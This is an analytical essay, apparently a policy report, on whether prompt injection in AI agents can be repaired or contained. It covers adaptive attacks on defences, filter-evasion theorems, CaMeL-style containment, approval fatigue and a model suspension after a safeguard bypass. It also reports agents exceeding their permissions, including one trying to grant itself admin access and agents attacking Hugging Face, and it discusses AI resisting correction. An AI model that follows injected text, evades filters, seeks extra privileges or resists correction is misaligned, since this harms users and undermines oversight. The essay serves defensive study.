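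*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences tested. It attributes these eight failures and the 12 in *The Attacker Moves Second* to the same underlying weakness, so they shouldn't be counted as 20 separate pieces of evidence.

The newer tests also include two defences that held. One was tested in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The attacks were trying to extract planted secrets, which are much easier for a program to look for than harm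 in general.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules outside the model. It reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. They used a small model and one type of hand-written attack, and they warn that a stronger attack might do better. Both defences that withstood attack put the decisive check outside the model, so they are evidence for containment but do not fix the model.

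### How much twelve failures prove

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how far a run of failures should move someone who began with even odds that a repair exists. If no repair exists, every attempt fails. If one does exist, most attempts may still fail because their designers have not found it. If each attempt had an 80 per cent chance of failing in that case, all 12 would fail with probability 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent. Twelve failures are therefore about 15 times as likely if no repair exists, and they raise the probability that none exists from 50 to about 94 per cent.

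The result depends heavily on that 80 per cent. If a repair exists but each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of failing to find it, all 12 attempts would fail with probability 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. The probability that no repair exists, given 12 failures, is then only about 65 per cent. In general, starting from even odds, the probability that no repair exists after *n* failures is 1/(1 + *qⁿ*), where *q* is the chance that an attempt fails even though a repair exists.

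The formula assumes that, if a repair exists, the attempts fail independently, which is doubtful here. Nasr and colleagues sort the 12 defences into four families: instructions added to the prompt, extra training, separate filters, and hidden checks that rely on the attacker not knowing something. If members of a family tend to fail together, 12 failures may provide little more evidence than four independent ones. The table shows how much this changes the probability that no repair exists.

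| Chance that an attempt fails even though a repair exists | After 12 independent failures | After 4 independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 71% |
| 95% | 65% | 55% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The bottom row covers the case in which researchers are trying the wrong kind of fix. Suppose that, before anyone had thought of parameterised queries, programmers had built 12 filters to recognise malicious surnames and all 12 had failed. Those failures would have been no evidence of whether a different kind of database command could solve the problem. All 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* leave the model with a single channel. Their failure is good evidence against that kind of repair, but much weaker evidence against a redesigned model that nobody has built.

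The starting odds matter too. Suppose someone begins 80 per cent confident that a repair exists, perhaps because engineers eventually found one for SQL injection. After 12 failed defences, the probability that no repair exists is 78 per cent if each defence had an 80 per cent chance of failing even when a repair exists, but only 32 per cent if that chance was 95 per cent. A legislator who hears that 12 defences have failed should therefore ask how different they were and whether anyone has tried changing the design.

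Repeated attacks on one model are not independent either. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. They describe this as a failure probability that climbs towards certainty. But if each attempt independently had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, attackers would succeed about 38 per cent of the time with ten attempts and 99 per cent with a hundred. The real figures are lower, probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts may not be enough to succeed on the harder ones.

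Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers had earlier spent a decade defending image-recognition systems against pictures altered to fool them, and that attackers regularly beat the published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. One approach did make systems robust, though only against the types of attack used in training. Its developers continually generated strong new attacks during training for the system to learn from. OpenAI similarly trains its browser agent against failures found by an automated attacker, then repeats the search. This is progress, but it is closer to continual patching than to a permanent fix.

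### What the impossibility theorems prove

A long list of failures can't prove that no repair exists. A theorem could, and several teams have published one about language models. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that screen a prompt before it reaches the model. Their main theorem, in its informal version, can be put like this. Take any program *G* that generates innocent prompts, provided that it can generate a great many different ones. Then there exist a second generator *G′*, about as fast as *G*, and a language model *M′* such that:

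- prompts from *G′* can make *M′* produce harmful output;
- no filter that runs significantly faster than *M′* can tell prompts from *G′* apart from prompts from *G*.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to set but slow to solve, even with many computers. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the setter multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, to get *r* raised to the power 2*ᵗ*, modulo *n*. As far as anyone knows, the solver has to do the squarings one after another. The setter, who knows the primes, can take a shortcut by first replacing 2*ᵗ* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

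If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The setter divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, finds a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. The shortcut saves little work here, but it saves an enormous amount when the primes are hundreds of digits long and there are billions of squarings.

In the proof, *G′* uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request, then disguises the result as an ordinary prompt. Ball and colleagues construct *M′* to remove the disguise, solve the puzzle and carry out the request. A filter that runs much faster than *M′* does not have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the prompt looks harmless.

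The theorem establishes that at least one such model could exist, not that every language model has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived flaws have become real before, citing a 2016 attack on smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed theoretical. This is a fair warning to anyone who sells a filter as a complete solution, but a single case is not enough to show how often theoretical flaws turn out to matter.

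The theorem also leaves many repairs open. It does not cover a filter that is as slow as the model, or one that can examine the model's internal workings. It also does not prevent engineers from restricting what a hijacked assistant can do. An assistant without access to email can't send a message, however well someone has disguised the request. Ball and colleagues conclude that good judgement has to be part of the model, which is a reason to look for repairs there.

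Another theorem in the same paper covers filters on the model's output, including filters that run for longer than the model. For this theorem, Ball and colleagues construct the measure of harm as well as the model. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. That may be why the output check in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* held, since it only had to catch a few known secrets.

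*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves, roughly, that if training leaves an unwanted behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt can make that behaviour likely, and longer prompts can make it likelier still. The proof treats the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and assumes that the two produce distinguishable text. Training that only makes bad behaviour rare therefore can't guarantee that the model will resist every prompt. But the prompt may be hard to find or too long for the system to accept, and a safeguard outside the model may block the unwanted output.

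Glukhov and colleagues (2023) argue that no filter can correctly decide, for every possible output, whether its meaning is permissible. They rely on a classic result that no general method can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. They also argue that permissible pieces can be combined into something forbidden. Kurakin and colleagues repeat one of the paper's examples, in which several routine file-management tasks together amount to a ransomware attack.

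However, a filter can be safe without being right about everything if it refuses whatever it can't verify. Its mistakes are then refusals of harmless work. Glukhov's argument therefore rules out only a filter that is both perfectly safe and never too strict. Being too strict might matter little for an agent that handles a few standard forms, but it could make a general assistant useless.

These theorems rule out some promised fixes, in particular a low-compute filter that secures any model without looking inside it. A legislator could reasonably use them to reject such a filter as the condition for ending a pause. None of them proves that developers can't repair prompt injection in a deployed email assistant.

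### SQL injection and Spectre

SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of breaches then led programmers to adopt safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites. For much of that time, a repair existed but developers were slow to adopt it. Widespread and lasting damage is therefore poor evidence that a weakness cannot be fixed, though it may strongly suggest that developers won't fix it without pressure.

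Spectre, a flaw in computer processors that researchers disclosed in January 2018, had a different outcome. Fast processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the work can let a hostile program infer secrets it should not be able to read. The flaw affected most fast processors then in use. In *Spectre Is Here to Stay* (2019), Mcilroy and colleagues at Google concluded that no known software measure removed it completely from existing hardware. Google's Chrome browser relied instead on keeping different websites in separate processes, so that a hostile page could reach fewer secrets.

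Processors without the guessing would have avoided the flaw, but they would have been too slow for most customers. Nobody could fully repair Spectre in existing chips. Manufacturers issued partial fixes, some of which slowed the chips, and changed later designs. The public kept using the old chips and accepted the remaining risk.

The comparison with Spectre weakens any argument that a flaw is intolerable just because it can't be fixed, but it doesn't show that hijackable agents are tolerable too. An attacker using Spectre generally has to run a program on the victim's machine, and gains only information. Hijacking an email agent may take no more than a message, and the agent can then send, delete or buy things. Vulnerable processors were also already in billions of machines when researchers found Spectre, whereas many organisations can still choose whether to give an agent access to their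 email.

### Whether anyone could control a superhuman AI

Some advocates of a pause on frontier development go much further and claim that nobody could control an AI far more capable than people. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a strong version of this claim in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). He argues that nobody has shown such control to be possible, and he draws on impossibility results from several fields to suggest that it is impossible.

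One of his arguments is that perfect obedience is impossible, because an AI ordered to disobey could obey only by disobeying. This paradox is real, but it matters little in practice. A soldier given the same order would face the same paradox, and armies still function. People need to be able to correct an AI and switch it off, and that doesn't require it to be able to carry out every possible order.

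Yampolskiy's appeal to the limits of computation is more serious. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will behave safely. Engineers get round this by writing a particular program in a form they can check, then proving what they need to know about it. But nobody writes frontier models in such a form, so while this approach might work for a different kind of AI, it gives little reassurance about the present kind.

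Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the claim that nobody can choose a trained model's goals, since many different goals could produce the same good behaviour during training. A system with the wrong goals and far greater abilities than ours would have reason to resist correction and might succeed, so there might be no chance to try again after the first serious failure. On this view, nobody would get to learn from repeated failures of a superhuman AI the way programmers learned to deal with SQL injection from a decade of breaches.

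Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nobody knows a method of control likely to work the first time it really matters, not that control is impossible in principle. Their position supports a pause better than Yampolskiy's does, because research could in principle produce such a method. If Yampolskiy is right, a ban would be the appropriate measure.

The record of failed defences can't settle this dispute, because nobody has yet tried to control a superhuman AI. In the formula above, *n* is zero and the odds do not change. Failures in weaker systems still provide some evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had adopted a course of action that nobody gave them, which supports the claim that training can produce unintended aims. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence that developers could not correct those aims in a more capable system.

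Critics have two good replies, both made by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Developers can read and change every number in a model, and they can run it repeatedly under test conditions, whereas an employer can do neither with an employee. Pessimists answer that people can read the numbers without understanding them. That is a fair objection to relying on inspection but a weaker one to relying on testing, since repeated tests can reveal bad behaviour even when nobody knows its cause.

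The other reply is that capabilities grow in steps, so developers can learn from failures at each step while they are still recoverable, and use the systems they already trust to monitor the next ones. Ball and colleagues challenge this plan by applying their theorems to "Scientist AI", a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a system without goals of its own that could screen the actions of a more powerful agent. They conclude that it could not reliably block every harmful prompt. As with their other results, the proof depends on a model constructed to defeat the filter. It shows that the plan has no general guarantee, but not how often it would fail with real systems.

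The main question is whether success in controlling systems that cannot overpower people is evidence about systems that can. A weaker AI with the wrong goals might behave well only because misbehaviour would fail, and stop once misbehaviour would succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives some reason to worry, because the defences it tested looked nearly perfect until attackers adapted to them. The analogy is imperfect, since developers shape what a model tends to do but have no such influence over outside attackers. The optimists' case would become stronger if methods of control that worked on one generation of models kept working on much more capable ones. If each new generation defeated the old methods and needed new ones, it would be harder to dismiss the pessimists' fear that control will fail the first time it matters.

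## Building a safe system around an unreliable model

A stranger who fools an AI model does harm only if the surrounding software acts on the result, so engineers who can't repair the model can change the software instead. They can decide what the agent reads, which actions it can take and when it must stop to ask, and enforce those decisions with ordinary code that a malicious email can't alter. If such containment works, the product can be fixed even though the model can't, and the second premise of the case for a pause fails for agents built this way.

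### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, an influential design from Google DeepMind. CaMeL develops programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide an agent's work between a model that plans without ever reading untrusted data and a second model that reads that data but can't act.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate the design with a small task. A user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a channel's messages and tell him that a meeting is at 3 p.m. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

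1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program: read the messages, extract Bob's address, send him the note.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the messages as a variable and never shows them to the planning model.
3. Extracting the address requires some understanding of the text, so the interpreter passes the messages to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. It can only return a value, in this case an email address.
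4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so Bob's address counts as untrusted because it came from the messages.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with rules that the system's developer has written, and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose one message tells the agent to forward the user's whole mailbox to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads that message, and it can't send anything even if it follows the instruction. The program contains a single command to send something, which the planning model wrote before the quarantined model read any messages. CaMeL's main guarantee, called control-flow integrity, is that untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add an action.

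An attacker can still supply false information. If a message gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may return it, and the program will send the note to the wrong person while running exactly as planned. The tags are meant to catch this. A developer could write a rule against sending anything to an address from an untrusted source, but that rule would also block the request when the address is correct. CaMeL limits what an agent does but doesn't ensure that what it writes is true. The bakery's newsletter would therefore still work on an email assistant protected by CaMeL, because the quarantined model writes the summary and could put the bakery first.

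### What the guarantee costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals in simulated office, messaging, banking and travel software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results, in which CaMeL was much more secure than methods that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. However, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar Microsoft system, reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent.

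Much of this loss occurs because the planning model has to write code for data it will never see. Developers must therefore first document the format of every tool's output, and some tasks can't be planned in advance at all. If a user asks the assistant to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, the necessary actions depend on a list the planning model isn't allowed to read.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) find in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on the rules in the fifth step also halves CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Many published figures leave out this loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues, for example, ran CaMeL without such rules because the choice of rules would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. That is a sensible way to study control-flow integrity, but the resulting figures are for a system that prevents new actions and does nothing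 about false addresses, and a bank would need protection from both.

Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. One occurs when a program reveals something by skipping a step, a problem that computer scientists first described decades ago. The other occurs because the software around the interpreter can retry a blocked program, and retries can reveal a secret a little at a time. Programmers can correct mistakes like these more readily than a flaw inside a trained model. But CaMeL came without a mathematical proof that its tracking is sound, so nobody could rule out further leaks.

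### Successors in 2026

Garby and colleagues supplied such a proof, checked by computer, for their own design. With its protections always on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its rules, and it resisted attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs. As the two failures illustrate, proving that software enforces its rules does not prove that the rules prevent every harmful outcome.

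Combining protected agents can also remove the protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three cooperating agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. After the researchers planted an instruction in the applicants' database, the third agent also emailed the data to an outside address. This happened because the first agent had put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted data source has this gap.

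Their remedy is a separate channel for data passed between agents. They tested it with five models, running 949 attacked tasks on each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the separate channel. Most of the successes without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so these attacks were too weak to measure what the design adds to a strong model. For such a model, the design's value depends on its guarantee, which holds however well an attack is worded.

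The same study gives some reason to expect the performance loss to shrink as models improve. On a second benchmark, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Adding the separate channel reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than 1 point for those two. Five models are too few to establish a trend, though it makes sense that better planners would cope better with planning without seeing untrusted data.

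Nikolaou and colleagues try to recover some of the lost work by checking the whole plan before it runs. In one example, a security team forbids disconnecting a computer without approval. If a plan omits the approval, their software finds the faulty sequence and returns it to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The check is conservative, so it may reject some safe plans. It also can't replace the checks made while the program runs, because some facts only become known then.

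Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are much harder to contain. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee, such as a pop-up or a failed click. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. Even so, the protected agents kept at most 57 per cent of frontier models' performance.

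They also remained open to deception. An attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent would follow its plan, click on the notice and arrive at the attacker's site. Rules about individual actions are little help because the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

### The Rule of Two on an email assistant

Most developers won't rebuild their agents around a new interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers them a simpler test. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

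- it processes untrusted input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The worst attacks on an email assistant work only if the assistant can read the attacker's message, access the user's private correspondence and send mail. In Meta's example, a spam message tells the assistant to collect that correspondence and send it to the attacker.

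Removing untrusted input would mean reading only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. The assistant would never see the bakery's newsletter, but it would also miss most of what the user wanted summarised, and a friend's hacked account could still deliver an attack. Removing sensitive access would mean running the assistant in a test mailbox with nothing private in it, which is safe but useless for managing real email. The third option, restricting what the assistant can send, keeps it most useful. The assistant reads everything and drafts replies, but it sends them only to approved recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

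This third version must also cover deleting a message or marking it as read, because these changes can do harm, as in the contest scenario with the missed contract deadline. An assistant that follows the rule should therefore leave the mailbox unchanged unless the user approves the change.

Even then, as Meta acknowledges, the rule doesn't prevent an agent from giving false information. The assistant may repeat a fraudster's false notice about a supplier's bank account in its summary, and the user may pay. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes injection as increasingly a problem of judgement, and finds that current classifiers can't detect manipulation that depends on context. The rule protects the user only by letting her decide whether to pay, so she needs to know that the notice came from a stranger.

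Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person, or "another reliable means of validation", supervises it, so the rule's value in practice depends on how well that supervision works. The agents in AI Now's Friendly Fire study had all three properties, and the classifier supervising them approved the attacker's program. Meta presents the rule as a design guide, without test results.

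### Isolation and least privilege

Isolation means running an agent in an environment, often called a sandbox, that cuts it off from other files, machines or networks. Least privilege means giving it only the permissions its current task requires. Both are meant to leave an attacker with little to gain, on the assumption that someone will eventually hijack the agent.

The flaws in Claude Code's sandbox that AI Now cites show that isolation can fail, but they are a weaker argument for a pause than the flaw in the model. An attacker has to both hijack the agent and escape its sandbox, and the developer can fix the sandbox with an ordinary software update. Researchers have measured isolation much less than human approval, so it is hard to say how often a determined attacker would succeed at both steps.

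A more common problem may be that people don't use the protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls its sandbox "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Programmers loosen permissions for similar reasons. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

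Agents can also undermine least privilege. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A classifier blocked the attempt. The agent should therefore not decide which permissions a task needs.

Enforcing narrow permissions with ordinary code has produced encouraging results. Progent, the rule-checker that Narisetty and colleagues tested, stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But about one attack in 24 still got through, and someone had to write the rules that Progent enforced.

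### Human approval

Anthropic's own data strongly supports the AI Now Institute's warning about tired approvers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

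At that rate, human approval would stop about one dangerous command in seven. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem. In normal use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, which isn't necessarily careless, since most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests people pay more attention when an agent asks for fewer and larger decisions.

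Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approvals with a classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in interrupting users less often. It also compared sessions that its monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may reflect the kind of work each group was doing.

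The experiment also didn't include dangerous commands disguised by an attacker who had studied the classifier. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier against deliberately constructed attacks, it missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Friendly Fire shows that an attacker can defeat such a classifier in practice. AI Now is right that tired people are a poor safeguard, and the classifier does catch more, as Anthropic says, but neither safeguard is reliable enough to be the only one preventing a stranger from getting a company's passwords.

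A better approach is to ask people less often. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA that tracks the source of its data, as CaMeL does, but also plans its actions to comply with the rules it has to follow. It asks the user only when an action would break a rule. With one model, o3-mini, it finished 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without human help, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

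These figures are a partial answer to the objection that strict limits remove the automation people wanted. A contained agent finishes fewer tasks than an unrestricted one, but it can finish many more without help than an agent that keeps stopping for permission. The fair comparison depends on what the organisation would otherwise use, and an organisation that handles payments or medical records should not be using an unrestricted agent.

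PRUDENTIA still relies on people for difficult cases. Kolluri and colleagues count no successful attacks on AgentDojo partly because they assume that a person would notice and stop a malicious action, but Anthropic's testers usually failed to do so. PRUDENTIA also lets a user approve an untrusted email as a whole, so that the agent can complete ten tasks listed in it without asking for approval each time. This saves effort, but a user who mistakenly approves a malicious email could let the attacker carry out all ten actions.

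PRUDENTIA did better on WASP, a test that uses simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Attackers diverted an ordinary agent in between 14.6 and 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no human help. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or vote for a post, which the agent could do without reading anything a stranger had written.

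### What the 2026 system cards add

The system cards that developers publish with new models show how much the agent's environment affects how often prompt injections succeed. According to VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 57.1 per cent of the time, even with safeguards.

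Safeguards later became far more effective, at least in Anthropic's tests. In May 2026, according to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent using Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 per cent with them. The software around the model stopped about 98 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded against the model alone. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 is harder to compare because it covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

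The models have improved too. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent were in resisting prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browsing. According to figures Schneier quotes, single attempts succeed against Opus 5 0.2 per cent of the time, down from 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8, nearly three times the rate for Opus 5.

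Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran a further comparison for Anthropic with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 with Claude Code's classifier on. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83 per cent succeeded with OpenAI's equivalent safeguard and 19.03 per cent with full access. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so none of the systems faced an attacker who was adapting to it. OpenAI has since updated its safeguard.

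Suppose an attacker sends one message to 100,000 email assistants, and each message has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, the same as a single attempt had against Opus 5. The attacker would hijack about 200 assistants. If those assistants can read private mail and send messages freely, the attacker could steal the contents of up to 200 mailboxes. If they can only write summaries and drafts, the attacker could produce about 200 misleading summaries, some of which may still cause losses. Better models reduce the number of hijacked assistants, and containment limits what each one can do, so containment is still needed as models improve.

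### Which uses containment makes tolerable

Containment is strong enough when a hijacked agent can do little and a person can easily notice or undo the damage. An email assistant that reads everything but can't send, delete or pay on its own meets this standard, provided its user treats its summaries as unverified. So do agents with narrow, predictable jobs, such as one that takes appointment requests and can only add them to a calendar. For these jobs, the planning model can write the agent's program in advance, and the developer can write rules that rarely block legitimate actions. A coding agent can reasonably inspect strangers' software on a disposable machine that holds no passwords and has no network connection, as long as nobody relies on its verdict alone.

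The residual risk is too high for an agent that reads strangers' text, holds valuable credentials and can pay, publish or delete with only a classifier or a tired user to stop it. The same applies to agents that operate a screen while logged in to someone's bank or company accounts. The best structural defence for these screen-operating agents reduces frontier performance by at least 43 per cent and still lets an attacker choose where the agent clicks. AI Now's advice against deployment is sound at present for both kinds of agent, though a developer could often reduce the risk to a tolerable level by removing one of the agent's powers.

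Containment also does little when the danger comes from the agent's answer. Suppose an electricity company asks an isolated agent whether some control software is safe to install, and the software's author has hidden text in it to make the agent say yes. The agent has taken no forbidden action, but the company may now install the software. The agent can still help by pointing to possible faults for an engineer to confirm, but its approval shouldn't count as evidence that the software is safe.

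These designs offer much weaker assurance for frontier models that might pursue aims of their own. CaMeL and PRUDENTIA both rely on the planning model being trustworthy and protect it from hostile text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went wrong without any hostile text, and a planning model with the same fault could write the harmful action into the program. Isolation and narrow permissions would still limit what the model could reach, but that barrier would have to withstand the most capable system inside it, which may be better at finding software flaws than the barrier's builders.

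## When a weakness becomes a danger

A weakness that nobody can repair may still do almost no harm, as in the example of the bakery's newsletter. Advocates of a pause must also show that someone can exploit the weakness, that this will happen outside a laboratory, and that the damage will be serious. In June 2026 the US government forced one of the most powerful AI models off the market because researchers had found a way past its safeguards, although nobody had reported any harm from it. A month later, AI agents broke into a real company during a test.

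### From flaw to large-scale harm

A weakness becomes a large-scale danger in stages, and evidence for one stage does not establish the next. The email assistant illustrates them:

| Stage | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The assistant follows instructions in a newsletter | A known cause in the design, or failures across many systems |
| Working attack | A test message makes the assistant forward private mail | A repeatable demonstration with the product's normal permissions and defences switched on, and a success rate |
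| Incident | A real user loses private mail | Records of what happened, and reason to think the AI was a cause |
| Harm at scale | Thousands of users lose mail or money | Counts of victims and losses, or a forecast with stated assumptions |

Most published security research covers the first two stages. To estimate the harm from a working attack, an analyst also needs to know how often attackers try and what they gain when they succeed. In a simple model, the expected number of hijacked assistants is *N* × *a* × *s*, where *N* is the number of assistants in use, *a* is the number of attacks on each per year and *s* is the chance that an attack succeeds. Multiplying by the average loss, *L*, gives the expected annual damage.

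Suppose a million people use the assistant, each receives one hostile message a year, and 0.2 per cent of these messages work. Attackers would hijack 2,000 assistants a year. If each hijacking costs the user $500, the annual damage is $1 million. If each only produces a misleading summary that costs $5 to sort out, the damage is $10,000. A security test measures the success rate, *s*, which is the same in both cases.

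Forecasts matter more for frontier models because advocates of a pause want to act before large-scale harm occurs. Forecasters still have to explain how a demonstrated attack would lead to that harm and what would prevent it. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 shows how hard this is when officials have a few hours to decide.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find previously unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools. On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5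 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that block requests for dangerous help with hacking. Anyone who got past all of those safeguards would have the abilities Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past some of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the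 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that in a call at 1 p.m. the company was told to take down both models within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

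The government had formally restricted who could use the models, which in practice forced a recall. It had published no conditions for lifting the restriction.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), describing the bypass as narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would have unblocked a wide range of hacking help.

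The company also argued that the bypass had not reached anything dangerous. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. In its view, Amazon's technique had only reached this "safety margin".

Its most important objection was that weaker models gave the same results. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If so, an attacker gained nothing by bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

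Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion. The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and advises the Commerce Department. She read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had planted flaws. She considers what the model did ordinary defensive work, the finding, fixing and testing that security teams do every day.

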